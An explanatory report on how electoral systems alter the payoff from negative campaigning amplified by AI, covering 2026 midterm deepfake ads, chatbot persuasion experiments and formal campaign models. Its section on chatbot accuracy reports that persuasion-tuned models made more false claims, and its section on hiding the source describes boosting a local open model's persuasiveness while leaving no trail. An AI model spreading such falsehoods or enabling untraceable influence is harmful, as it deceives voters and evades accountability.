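# Whether electoral rules change the payoff from AI-driven attack campaigning

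## Attack campaigning and the main ways of electing people

Attack campaigning, which most researchers call negative campaigning, means criticising an opponent's record, policies or character to win an election. As early as the American presidential race of 1828, critics accused Andrew Jackson of murder and cannibalism, according to Vanderbilt University's *Negative ads play crucial role in political campaigns, says Vanderbilt professor* (2006). More recently, *Why We Need to Pay Attention (Again) to Negative Campaigning*, by the political scientist Alessandro Nai, cites studies that found attacks in almost one in five of parties' Facebook posts during the 2019 European elections, and in more than a third of the television ads aired in the months before the 2020 American presidential election.

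Countries differ in how they turn votes into winners, and an attack that helps the attacker under one electoral rule may not do so under another, or may even help someone else. This matters more now that artificial intelligence lets campaigns produce attacks cheaply and in volume, including deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made videos, images or audio of real people saying or doing things they never said or did.

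### What counts as an attack

The widest definition in use comes from John Geer, a political scientist at Vanderbilt, who counts as negative any criticism that one candidate makes of another during a campaign. Its great advantage is that researchers can apply it without judging whether the criticism was fair. But it puts a complaint about a vote on taxes in the same class as a rumour about a marriage. Read literally, it also leaves out attacks by outside groups, meaning organisations that campaign for or against a candidate but are separate from the candidates' own campaigns. Many messages both praise their sponsor and criticise the opponent, and researchers call these "contrast" messages.

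Character assassination is narrower. In *Character assassination in politics*, Keohane, Icks and colleagues (2025) define it as the deliberate destruction of a person's reputation or credibility through attacks on their character. Their definition includes justified attacks, such as a dissident exposing a dictator's real crimes, though they acknowledge that ordinary speakers would not expect this. In discussions of campaigns, the term usually has the harsher meaning of a personal attack on an opponent, often misleading or invented, rather than an attack on their policies or record.

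Voters do seem to treat personal attacks differently from attacks on policy. Duggan, Milazzo and colleagues (2025), in *Personal attacks or policy debates?*, showed 1,664 people in Britain a pair of election leaflets from an imaginary Labour–Conservative contest. The sitting member's leaflet was always neutral. The challenger's leaflet always praised the challenger, and for some respondents it also attacked the opponent's policies, the opponent's person, or both. On a scale from 0 to 10, respondents rated the leaflet with a personal attack 1.7 points more negative than the one with no attack. The rating for the policy attack fell between the two. Only the leaflets with a personal attack lowered respondents' opinion of the attacker. These attacks were mild by American standards. An earlier American experiment used a candidate's failed marriages as its example of a personal attack, whereas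 British leaflets almost never mention family life and instead criticise an elite schooling, a career in banking or a home outside the constituency. What voters count as personal or unfair therefore varies between countries.

Whether a message is fabricated is a separate question from whether it attacks a person or a policy. A true message can attack a person, for example by citing a fraud conviction, and an invented one can attack a policy, as when a forged clip shows a candidate promising to abolish pensions. Fabrication also predates AI. Shiraev, Samoilenko and colleagues, in *Glossary of terms related to Character Assassination*, list misquotation among the common techniques and note that *kompromat*, the Russian term for compromising material about public figures, may be genuine or forged.

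### Attacks as information for voters

Some scholars hold that voters would be worse off without attacks. A reviewer of Geer's *In Defense of Negativity* (2006) summarised the argument as being that no candidate can be expected to discuss their own weaknesses fairly, so the opposition has to do it. Geer studied American presidential ads from 1960 to 2004 and found that attacks dealt more with issues than self-praise did, and more often came with evidence. Mattes and Redlawsk add in *The Positive Case for Negative Campaigning* that much of the dislike of attacks found in surveys comes from questions that lump baseless attacks together with credible ones.

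Polborn and Yi (2004), in *A rational choice model of informative positive and negative campaigning*, worked the argument out formally. In their model each candidate has two qualities. One, *w*, covers things candidates can demonstrate about themselves, such as experience or a platform. The other, *v*, covers integrity and the absence of scandal, which candidates cannot prove about themselves because there are too many possible scandals to rule out one by one. Only an opponent can credibly reveal it. Since voters pay limited attention, each candidate sends a single message, revealing either their own *w* or the opponent's *v*. The deciding voter then chooses candidate 1 if

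E(v₁ + w₁) + z ≥ E(v₂ + w₂),

where E is the voter's expectation after hearing both messages and z is a random shock that averages zero.

Suppose the voter initially expects 5 out of 10 on every quality, while candidate 1 knows that their own *w* is 6 and the opponent's *v* is 2. Self-praise improves candidate 1's margin by one point and an attack improves it by three, so candidate 1 attacks and the voter learns about a real weakness in the opponent. This ignores what the voter infers from the message candidate 1 did not send. A positive campaign is also mildly good news about the opponent, because a candidate who had something terrible to reveal would have revealed it.

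These results depend on Polborn and Yi's explicit assumption that messages are truthful and verifiable. They grant that real ads distort, but argue that a candidate caught in an outright lie is badly damaged by it, and that ads prompt newspapers to investigate independently. Fabricated attacks violate the assumption. If candidate 1 can display a *v* of 2 for an opponent whose true *v* is 9, the attack no longer informs anyone, and voters who know that such forgeries circulate have reason to discount true attacks too. The model dates from 2004, and the penalty for being caught, which is part of its defence, may be much smaller for an anonymous account than for a named candidate.

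The evidence from voters is divided. Kahn and Kenney (1999), in *Do Negative Campaigns Mobilize or Suppress Turnout?*, studied campaigns for the United States Senate and found that people distinguish useful criticism from harsh, irrelevant mudslinging. Turnout rose with the share of legitimate criticism and fell when campaigns turned to unsubstantiated attacks. Contrary to Geer, survey respondents in the field experiment in *Negative campaigning, fundraising, and voter turnout* rated the candidates' positive messages as more informative than the negative ones. Nai thinks attack campaigning does harm on the whole and points to research linking it to lower trust in government and greater hostility between party camps, but he accepts that exposing corruption or abuse of power is legitimate and sometimes a duty. A reform that halved the number of attacks would therefore not necessarily leave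 voters better off, since the effect would depend on which attacks disappeared.

### How votes become seats

In a plurality election, also called first past the post, each voter marks one candidate and whoever gets the most votes wins, even without a majority. The United Kingdom elects its House of Commons this way, with one member from each of 650 constituencies (Venice Commission, *Report on Proportional Electoral Systems*, 2015). The United States, Canada and India use the same rule (Australian Electoral Commission, *Preferential voting*).

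Australia elects its House of Representatives by ranked-choice voting, called preferential voting in Australia and instant runoff elsewhere. Voters number the candidates in order of preference. If nobody has more than half of the first choices, officials eliminate the last-placed candidate and pass each of those ballots to the voter's next choice, repeating this until one candidate has more than half. A ballot passed on this way is called a transfer. Some versions of the rule require voters to rank every candidate. Others let them rank fewer, and a ballot drops out of the count once all the candidates ranked on it have been eliminated.

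A two-round election also requires a majority, but voters may have to return to the polls to produce one. In France, a presidential candidate needs more than half of the votes cast to win in the first round. Otherwise, the top two candidates meet in a second round two weeks later, according to *Presidential election* on Service-Public, the French government's information site. The next election has its first round on 18 April 2027 and its second on 2 May. Unlike an Australian voter, who ranks the candidates on a single day, a French voter sees the first result and two more weeks of campaigning before choosing again.

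Proportional representation gives parties seats in rough proportion to their votes, and most such systems use party lists. With a closed list, the party sets the order of its candidates and voters can only choose a party. Israel, which treats the whole country as a single constituency, is a closed-list country according to Wikiwand's *Closed list*, a copy of the Wikipedia entry. With an open list, voters also influence which of the party's candidates get in. Söderlund's *Party and Candidate as Objects of Electoral Choice* describes how Finnish voters choose one candidate from a party's list, and how these personal votes decide the final order. A Finnish candidate thus competes with party colleagues as well as with other parties.

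The single transferable vote uses ranked ballots to fill several seats at once, which gives roughly proportional results without party lists. Ireland elects its lower house, the Dáil, this way in constituencies of three to five seats. According to the Electoral Commission's *Ireland’s voting system*, officials set the quota of votes needed to win a seat by dividing the valid votes by one more than the number of seats, then adding one. With 60,000 votes and four seats, the quota is 60,000 ÷ 5 + 1 = 12,001. Eliminated candidates' votes pass to the next choices marked on the ballots, and a winner's votes beyond the quota can too. Ireland uses the same ballot to elect its president, but with a single seat the quota is half the votes plus one, so the contest is an ordinary ranked-choice election.

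New Zealand uses a mixed-member proportional (MMP) system, which combines local members with party lists. Each voter casts one vote for a local candidate and one for a party. The local candidate with the most votes wins. The party vote largely determines how many of the 120 seats go to each party that wins at least 5% of that vote or one local seat (Electoral Commission, *What is MMP?*). A party with 30% of the party vote is due about 36 seats. If its candidates have won 20 local contests, it fills the other 16 from its list. One party seldom wins enough seats to govern alone, so parties usually have to bargain with rivals after the election.

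Of the 61 countries that the Venice Commission examined in 2015, 56 used a proportional or mixed system for at least one chamber of parliament. But research on attack campaigning has concentrated on the United States, as Duggan and colleagues point out, so the best-studied attacks come from plurality elections, which most of those countries do not hold.

### One set of ballots, two winners

Take 100 invented ballots for three candidates competing for one seat.

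| Ballots | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Avery | Clark | Brook |
| 35 | Brook | Clark | Avery |
| 18 | Clark | Brook | Avery |
| 7 | Clark | Avery | Brook |

Under plurality, only first choices count. Avery has 40, Brook 35 and Clark 25, so Avery wins although 60 of the 100 voters preferred someone else.

Under ranked-choice voting, nobody has reached 51 votes, so Clark, in last place, is eliminated. Of Clark's 25 ballots, 18 go to Brook and 7 to Avery, and Brook wins by 53 to 47. A two-round election would end the same way if everybody voted again and nobody changed their mind. Clark would have beaten either rival head-to-head, by 60 to 40 against Avery and 65 to 35 against Brook, but wins under none of these rules.

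### What a rule could change

People who claim that a voting rule discourages attacks may mean different things. The rule might change how many attacks campaigns make, or how far each attack moves votes and towards whom. Or it might change neither of these, only what a moved vote is worth.

The number of attacks, their effect on opinion and their effect on the result can vary independently, and each needs its own kind of evidence. Counting hostile ads before and after a reform measures the number of attacks but not their effect. A leaflet experiment like the British one measures a change in opinion, but it doesn't count votes under any electoral rule. The effect on the result can partly be calculated. Suppose that Brook attacks Clark, and that five of the 18 Clark supporters who ranked Brook second take offence and rank Avery second instead. Under plurality the result is the same, because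 no first choice has changed. Under ranked-choice voting, Brook's final count falls from 53 to 48 and Avery's rises from 47 to 52, so Avery wins the seat instead of Brook.

Writers use the phrase "third-party effects" for two unrelated things. One is spillover, the support an attack sends to a candidate who was neither the attacker nor the target. Duggan and colleagues cite research from multiparty systems suggesting that these candidates may be the main beneficiaries. The other is attacks by outside groups. Spillover requires at least one candidate besides the attacker and the target whom voters are willing to consider. Outside groups can attack even in a two-candidate race, and offended voters can't vote against the group because it isn't on the ballot.

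## What AI changes about attacks

Current AI tools let a campaign make attacks more cheaply, in more versions, and with more convincing images and audio. They can also argue with voters one at a time, and they give attackers new ways to stay anonymous. Researchers have measured some of these changes carefully, especially how persuasive chatbots are. For others, such as the savings on production, there are only rough figures and the opinions of industry observers.

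### Cheaper attacks

NBC News' *AI-generated ads are trickling into political campaigns, sparking big worries* cites the media-buying company Media Culture, which estimates that a political ad costs from about $1,000 to orders of magnitude more, depending on casting, editing and distribution. That range is too wide to show how much AI saves. AI probably saves the most on scenes that never took place. In Tuquero (2026), *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions*, Adrian Shelley of the advocacy group Public Citizen says that such falsehoods once required "a full movie studio" and that few candidates would have gone to the trouble.

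Small campaigns now use AI in attack ads. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes a parody by Kat Wall, a Republican running for a seat in the Texas House, which used a cloned voice and altered footage of her opponent alongside fake versions of Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping. Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) reports that in a Republican runoff for lieutenant governor of Alabama, one candidate's ad featured an AI raccoon that posed as his opponent's pet and accused the opponent of cheating in elections. The article describes AI as almost exclusively a tool for attack ads. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* mentions two exceptions, an ad that showed Andrew Cuomo, a candidate for mayor of New York, working as a subway conductor and a window washer, and another that enlarged the crowd around Jasmine Crockett, a Democrat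 running for the Senate in Texas.

### Spending on AI ads in the 2026 midterms

The best record of this growth comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks American political advertising. Its staff look for ads with AI disclaimers, follow news reports of AI ads, and do their own checks for AI visuals and deepfakes. The project published its first count in late May in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) and updated it in September in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reports the project's October figures, and Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) gives a total published after the election.

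| Date of count | AI ads found | Spending on them | Republican share | Ads that did not disclose AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | at least $19.7 million | – | – |
| 4 September | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% of ads, 83% of spending | 69% |
| 11 October | 220 | over $137 million | 81% of ads, 88% of spending | over 70% |
| After the election | – | $187 million | 90% of ads | – |

The Wesleyan group detected less than $50,000 of such spending in the 2024 elections. All the figures are undercounts, because no federal rule requires a disclaimer and a skilled editor can leave no visible trace of AI.

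The last party figure, 90%, needs some caution. For the Republican share to rise from 81% of 220 ads to 90%, Republican sponsors would have had to release about 200 more AI ads in the final weeks while nobody else released any. The 90% probably comes from a different count or refers to money rather than ads. Either way, the imbalance is large. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan group, told Rogelberg that Republican voters are more likely to react neutrally or favourably to AI ads because their leaders have praised the technology. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) adds that many Democratic operatives worried about privacy and their own jobs.

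The disclosure figures cover every use of AI, from deepfakes to stock shots of a handshake, so they don't show how many deepfakes ran without a label. In September, ads without a disclaimer made up 69% of the ads and 78% of the spending, so sponsors spent more per ad on these, on average, than on ads with a disclaimer.

AI ads were still a small part of the 2026 campaign, and most attack campaigning did not use AI. Total ad spending for the cycle had passed $7 billion by 29 October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), so the known AI ads accounted for less than 3% of it. Outside groups reported spending $2.5 billion against candidates in the Senate and House races alone, according to federal filings tallied in Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026).

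### Realistic fakes: the case of James Talarico

Three Republican or conservative sponsors made deepfakes of James Talarico, a Democratic state representative who ran for the United States Senate in Texas in 2026.

In March the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's Senate campaign organisation, released an 85-second video of a fake James Talarico. The fake looks into the camera and reads out old posts that the real Talarico wrote about race, religion and transgender issues. It also praises the posts with remarks such as "oh, this one is so touching". There is no evidence that Talarico ever made these remarks. Dale reports in *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico* that the words "AI GENERATED" stayed on screen for almost the whole video, but in small, mostly faint type in a bottom corner. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California,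 Berkeley, called the video hyper-realistic and said he missed the label on his first viewing.

In June a conservative group, Citizens for Sanity, posted six AI ads over several days. One showed Talarico in a dress, singing a parody of "My Favorite Things" about changing the gender of "all your offspring", though he opposes gender reassignment surgery for minors. Another showed him rolling out a welcome mat at the border for armed men. He had said that the border should have a welcome mat and a lock on the door, but the ad left out the lock. According to Tuquero, the ads appeared on Facebook users' screens about 1.4 million times.

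The third sponsor was Talarico's Republican opponent, the Texas attorney general Ken Paxton. His ad showed a fake Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a monologue on God and gender. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* found that the monologue drew on real remarks but changed some wording and removed context.

All three sponsors mixed true material with invention, so their ads don't fit easily into Polborn and Yi's model, which assumes that messages are truthful and verifiable. A voter who checked the committee's video would find that the posts were genuine and might then believe the invented gloating too. The video also showed a likeness of the candidate reading old posts aloud, which Farid thought could itself mislead because seeing a candidate say the words "lands differently".

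Realism has improved quickly. In January, Paxton's campaign shared a clip of his primary opponent, Senator John Cornyn, dancing with Crockett, and The Texas Tribune could point to unnatural movements and faceless people in the background. The committee's video came out two months later. However, different people made the two videos, and neither comparing them nor consulting experts shows how realism affects votes. Obvious fakes may do damage too. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios that people can keep a bad feeling about a politician even when they recognise the clip as synthetic. Nate Persily of Stanford worries more about politicians dismissing genuine recordings as deepfakes.

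### Many versions for many voters

AI lets a campaign write a different message for each voter at almost no cost, but there is only weak evidence that this tailoring, called microtargeting, makes AI-written messages more persuasive. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, used GPT-4 and personal data to write a message for each participant on the spot. The messages persuaded people, but the tailored ones had no statistically significant advantage over generic ones. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found the same on controversial issues in the United States. By contrast, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, report from four studies that political ads were more persuasive when matched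 to people's personalities.

The largest test so far suggests that personalisation makes a language model more persuasive, but only slightly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tried three ways of giving a model information about the person it was talking to. Personalisation added 0.43 points on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), compared with a total effect of eight to twelve points for the better models.

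These experiments concern the wording of a message. Campaigns also choose who receives it, and cheap versions may matter more for that choice. *Postmortem of AI ads* (Javaid, 2026) reports that the data AI companies collected during the midterms will help them serve future ads to very narrow audiences. An attacker who could show an ad only to people who already distrust the targeted candidate would keep it away from the voters most likely to take offence. This would directly affect backlash, the support an attacker loses by attacking, but none of the experiments above tested it.

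### Chatbots that argue with voters

Hackenburg and colleagues ran their experiments mainly to find out what makes a chatbot persuasive. 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom chatted with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a set position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement with a series of statements before and after. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The effect is the difference, in points, between the two groups' average opinions afterwards.

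The commercial models in the last of the three experiments had effects between 8.6 and 11.8 points. Both extremes came from versions of GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, which differed only in their later training, when a developer adjusts a finished model's behaviour. A tenfold increase in the computation used to build a model was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points, less than half the gap between the two versions.

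Conversation persuaded people more than a written message did. A chat with GPT-4o was 2.9 points (41%) more persuasive than a 200-word text by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the advantage was 3.6 points (52%). These figures imply that reading the text moved people by about 7 points and the chat by about 10, so roughly two thirds of the effect needed no conversation. An earlier American study by Argyle and colleagues found no clear gain from interaction.

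*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary participants, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions and eleven continental champions. AI was more persuasive than each group. Because the study used text, where AI has the advantage of speed, it doesn't show how the same debaters would do in face-to-face canvassing.

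The most direct evidence for elections comes from experiments in which chatbots argued for real candidates. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned people to a short conversation with an AI that favoured one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election. Among about 2,300 Americans, the chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while the one that argued for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118), the shift among the other side's supporters was about 10 points. These effects are larger than those of typical video ads. In a fourth experiment, chatbots also changed opinions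 on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

The differences between countries don't show the effect of electoral rules. The experiments recorded participants' stated preferences without converting them into seats or transferring them between candidates. The pattern doesn't fit the rules either. Canada elects its parliament by plurality, and almost every American state awards its presidential electors that way, yet the Canadian effect was close to Poland's, where the president is elected in two rounds. A simpler explanation is that by 2024 most Americans had already made up their minds about Trump, though the experiments did not test that. Since each chatbot argued for one of the top two candidates, the results also provide little evidence about spillover to others.

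The chatbot experiments also do not show whether attacking a candidate works better than promoting one. Lin and colleagues assigned each chatbot a candidate to support, but they did not assign some chatbots to praise that candidate and others to attack the rival, so a chatbot could do both. The British experiments concerned issues, not candidates. The leaflet experiment by Duggan and colleagues did compare praise alone with praise plus attack, but it involved no AI. The chatbot effects are therefore estimates of AI persuasion in general, and they may be too high or too low for attacks.

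### How long the effects last, and how accurate the chatbots are

Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained one month after the British conversations. If the chat moved people by about 10 points, about 4 points would remain. Lin and colleagues found that roughly a third of the effect on voters remained more than a month later. This fading hardly matters for an attack in the final week of a campaign, but most of the gain from an attack in June may be gone by a November election.

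The chatbots persuaded mainly by supplying facts or apparent facts. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models eight different strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Telling the models to provide new information worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling them to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when told to provide new information and fewer than 10 under the other instructions.

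The team used AI and professional fact-checkers to assess 466,769 claims and found that the training methods and instructions that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. David Rand of MIT, who worked on both this study and the one on elections, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*), "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." A likelier reason is that a model pushed to produce more and more facts runs out of good ones. In the election experiments, the chatbots that argued for candidates on the right made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, even though the researchers had instructed every chatbot to be truthful. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on both studies, Vargiu and Nai see this as a way for errors to spread unevenly between parties. A chatbot set up to argue hard against someone may therefore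 make false accusations that its sponsor never ordered.

Both studies are limited as guides to a real campaign because their participants had agreed to take part. In the election experiments, participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Nature Asia (2025) therefore cautions that the effects may not carry over to real political settings. Knowing this could make people more resistant, so it isn't clear whether the results overstate or understate the effect in a real campaign. The participants' willingness to talk to the AI is the bigger problem, because most voters will not spend nine minutes talking to a campaign's chatbot.

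### Hiding the source

An attacker who remains unknown can't suffer a backlash, so any tool that makes anonymity easier could change the payoff even if the attack is no more persuasive. AI has made such tools available to almost anyone. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small open model, which anyone can download, and added a second program that chose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching an older version of GPT-4o. Many such models run on a laptop, so an attacker who uses one needs no account with an AI company and leaves no record there for investigators to request.

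Anonymous AI attacks are hard to count, and no good count exists. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites reports that covert influence operations already hold text conversations with the public, and that AI writes a growing share of social media posts. In the best-known American case, New Hampshire voters received phone calls in 2024 in which a cloned voice of President Joe Biden urged them not to vote in the primary. A consultant to a rival Democratic candidate was later exposed as the person who commissioned the calls.

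The well-known deepfakes in the 2026 midterms had named sponsors, but viewers can't always learn much from a name. Tuquero describes Citizens for Sanity as a conservative nonprofit, while the Washington Examiner calls it a Republican political action committee, and the group did not answer Tuquero's questions. If two news organisations disagree about what kind of group it is, few viewers can have known whom to blame for its ads.

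### Reaching voters still costs money

A campaign that saves money on making an ad still has to get people to see it. By October, average spending on the 220 known AI ads was more than $600,000 per ad. If a conventional version would have cost $50,000 to produce, AI would have saved less than a tenth of the total. A few ads probably took most of the money, though, and a local candidate who posts a video for free saves nearly the whole cost. In expensive races, however, airtime is the main cost. The Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) reports that in two weeks of September and October, spending on the Republican side of the Senate races was 36% higher than on the Democratic side but bought only 20% more broadcast spots. Republicans relied more on outside groups, which pay more per ad, and saving on production would not have closed that gap.

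Posting an ad for free has its own limits. The polling site FiftyPlusOne argues in *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) that AI ads circulate online mostly among people who already support the candidate, and miss the voters the candidate needs. Dale reports that the Republican Senate committee is more hopeful and sees little downside in deepfakes, since even outraged news coverage gives an ad more attention. Both views can be right, because undecided voters who see news coverage of a fake also learn that it is fake.

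The same scarcity limits chatbots. In an imaginary district of 100,000 voters, if 2% agree to talk to a campaign's AI and the conversation changes the vote of 4% of those who do, the campaign gains 80 votes. A chatbot twice as persuasive would gain 160, whereas getting 20% of voters to talk would gain 800. If only a third of the effect lasts a month, the 80 votes shrink to about 27. AI may also help campaigns reach more voters. Telephone canvassing needs callers, who cost money and get tired, and a Republican operative told Axios that AI agents would soon be phoning voters. These agents would remove the shortage of callers, but people would still have to pick up the phone and keep listening. If AI calls become common, fewer people may do so.

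The midterms offer only weak evidence on this. Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won his race, although his side accounted for only 27% of the spending in the two weeks that the Wesleyan group examined. Javaid (2026) states her conclusion in the title of *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, which also quotes Republican strategists who say that campaigns are still learning how to use the technology. But Republicans lost up and down the ballot that year, including in places without notable deepfakes, and nobody can observe how Talarico would have done without the ads, which may have cost him a point or two.

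## How to work out whether an attack pays

Researchers usually treat an attack as a calculated choice. Walter and Nai, in *Explaining the Use of Attack Behaviour in the Electoral Battlefield*, describe the common assumption: a campaign attacks when it expects the benefits to outweigh the costs. Those benefits and costs fit into one sum:

payoff = gain from the target − backlash − spillover − later losses − cost

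The gain from the target is the support that moves from the person attacked to the attacker. The attacker also loses some support through backlash, and some support spills over to third candidates. Later losses arise when, after first choices are counted, the attacker needs transfers from eliminated candidates or coalition partners in parliament. The cost covers both making the attack and getting people to see it.

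The terms can be added together only if they are all measured in what the attacker wants, such as the chance of winning an office, a number of seats or a place in government. Votes are a poor unit because two extra points of the vote may decide a plurality election or change nothing, while under proportional representation they bring about two seats in every hundred. Votes also fail to capture the harm from spillover. The attacker loses no votes when the target's supporters move to a third candidate, and is worse off only if that candidate can use the extra support to win or to bargain.

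| Term | What the electoral rule changes | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the target | What each extra vote is worth | Possibly how many voters move |
| Backlash | What each lost vote is worth | How easily the attacker can hide, or keep the attack away from voters it would offend |
| Spillover | How many other candidates have a real chance | Little directly |
| Later losses | Whether the attacker will need rivals' voters or rival parties | Little, except by hiding the source |
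| Cost | Little | Production becomes much cheaper, airtime does not |

AI's effect on the gain from the target is the least certain entry. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) cites research suggesting that deepfakes are more likely to erode trust in elections and the media than to change how people see any one candidate. The chatbot experiments found larger shifts in opinion but did not separate attacks from praise.

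The loss terms can easily cancel the gain. A summary by the Polarization Research Lab, a group that studies political hostility, concludes that attackers tend to lose about as much support as they take from their targets, or more. Walter and Nai add that voters in countries with many parties often like several of them. An attack may put a voter off the target, but the voter then moves to their next choice, which may not be the attacker's party.

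Later losses are harder to see because they arrive after the attack has had its effect. Bernhardt and Ghosh (2019) modelled them for American primaries in *Positive and Negative Campaigning in Primary and General Elections*. Two challengers from one party compete to face an incumbent from the other. Each wants most of all to win the office, but would rather see the party rival win it than the incumbent. Self-praise in the primary still helps the winner in the general election. An attack on the party rival does not, because that rival is out of the race by then. If the attacker loses the primary, the damaged rival becomes the party's nominee. Bernhardt and Ghosh prove that when the effects of primary campaigning last long enough, two equally strong challengers spend more on praise than on attacks, even if attacks work better. In the general election, neither candidate needs the opponent later,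 and attacks get the larger share. For example, a candidate with 10 units of money, for whom attacks work twice as well as praise, spends 5.25 on attacks and 4.75 on praise.

Ranked-choice voting and coalition government also make an attacker depend on people from another camp, though Bernhardt and Ghosh modelled neither. According to *Measuring Negative Campaigning across Languages with Large Language Models* (2025), harsh attacks under proportional representation may spoil a party's chances of a coalition, especially attacks on parties with similar views.

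### Whom to attack in a three-way race

*Modeling Negative Campaigning* (Skaperdas and Grofman, 1995) gives the standard model of attacks under plurality. In the model, candidates divide their resources between praising themselves and attacking others, and an attack hurts the attacker as well as the target. With two candidates, the front-runner devotes more to self-praise and less to attacks than the opponent does. With three, nobody attacks the weaker of their two opponents, so every attack either comes from the front-runner or targets the front-runner. A third candidate who trails far behind does not attack.

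Theilmann and Wilhite later presented political consultants with hypothetical races, and the consultants made the choices the model predicts. This shows that the model matches how professionals think, but not that their choices win votes.

Glazer (1998), in *Strategic Positioning and Campaigning*, compares the three-candidate result with a three-way duel, in which the best shot may be the least likely to survive because both opponents aim at that person first. But he finds it unrealistic that, by this logic, a small extreme party could grow almost as large as the major parties before anyone attacked it. In his own model, large parties consider how easily they can win over the small party's voters as well as how many votes it has.

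The duel also suggests that the weakest candidate may win. Richman (2020), in *Victory by the Weakest*, worked out when this happens. Suppose three candidates start with 40, 38 and 31 points of support. The leader's attack takes 12 points from the runner-up, the runner-up's attack takes 11 from the leader, and each attacker loses 1 point to backlash. The third candidate gains 2 points from self-praise. The final scores are 28, 25 and 33, so the third candidate wins.

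Neither of the other two can win by changing strategy alone. If the leader attacks the third candidate instead, the runner-up is unharmed and wins. If the leader switches to self-praise and gains 2 points, their total is still only 31. Richman's real-world example is the 2009 Democratic primary for governor of Virginia. Creigh Deeds was third in the polls and had less money than his rivals, but won after one of them began attacking the other. Richman also disagrees with Skaperdas and Grofman, because his third-placed candidate sometimes does best by joining the attack.

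### Desposato's model of risky messages

In *Going Negative in Comparative Perspective* (2008), Scott Desposato set out to build a model of negative campaigning that would work under any electoral rule. The draft is unfinished and lacks the planned empirical test, so its results are predictions.

Each candidate begins with a level of *valence*, meaning qualities that all voters like, such as honesty and competence. Each then sends one message. Self-praise raises the candidate's valence, while an attack lowers a rival's valence and usually the attacker's own too. Voters support the candidate whose valence seems highest. Candidates care only about getting elected, not about how many votes they win.

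Nobody knows in advance how well a message will work. Desposato assumes that, on average, praise adds 0.5, an attack takes 1 from the target, and backlash takes 0.25 from the attacker. Each effect's standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) is as large as the average itself, so each has a 16% chance of going the wrong way, for example praise making a candidate less popular. He chose these values to compare electoral rules and did not estimate them from data.

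With two candidates, his formula gives the leader's chance of winning directly. The leader starts at 4 in both races, while the challenger starts at 3.9 in the close race and 2.4 in the lopsided one.

| Leader's message | Challenger's message | Leader's chance, close race | Leader's chance, lopsided race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | Praise | 56% | 99% |
| Praise | Attack | 45% | 88% |
| Attack | Praise | 62% | 95% |
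| Attack | Attack | 53% | 86% |

Three of these figures differ from the draft's by one to three points, but the candidates' best choices are the same with either set.

The challenger does better by attacking than by praising, whatever the leader does. In the close race the same is true of the leader, so both attack. In the lopsided race the leader responds to the challenger's attack with praise, which gives the leader an 88% chance of winning, against 86% for attacking back. An attack shifts the gap in the attacker's favour by 0.75 on average, against 0.5 for praise, but its result is much less predictable. That unpredictability helps a candidate who is far behind and needs an unusually large shift to win, but it puts a large lead at risk.

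These results depend on the assumed values. If attacks took no more from the target than praise gives the sender, the leader would always stay positive. If the backlash against attacks were strong enough, both candidates in a close race would praise themselves, and a challenger would attack only when desperate.

#### Why three close rivals may all stay positive

If three candidates each start at 4 and all praise themselves, each reaches 4.5 on average and has a one-in-three chance of winning. If candidate 2 attacks candidate 1 instead, while the others still praise themselves, candidate 1 falls to 3.5 and backlash lowers candidate 2 to 3.75. Candidate 3 reaches 4.5 and will probably win. In a two-candidate race, the same attack would have put candidate 2 ahead.

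Desposato simulated a close race of this kind, with candidate 1 slightly ahead. When all three praised themselves, candidates 2 and 3 had chances of 34% and 31%. If candidate 2 alone attacked candidate 1, candidate 2's chance fell to 5% and candidate 3's rose to 74%. If both attacked candidate 1, their chances were 40% and 43%, better than when all three praised themselves. But each could then do better still by leaving the attacking to the other, which would raise candidate 2's chance to 75%. The two are in a prisoner's dilemma, so both praise themselves even though both would gain if they could trust each other to attack.

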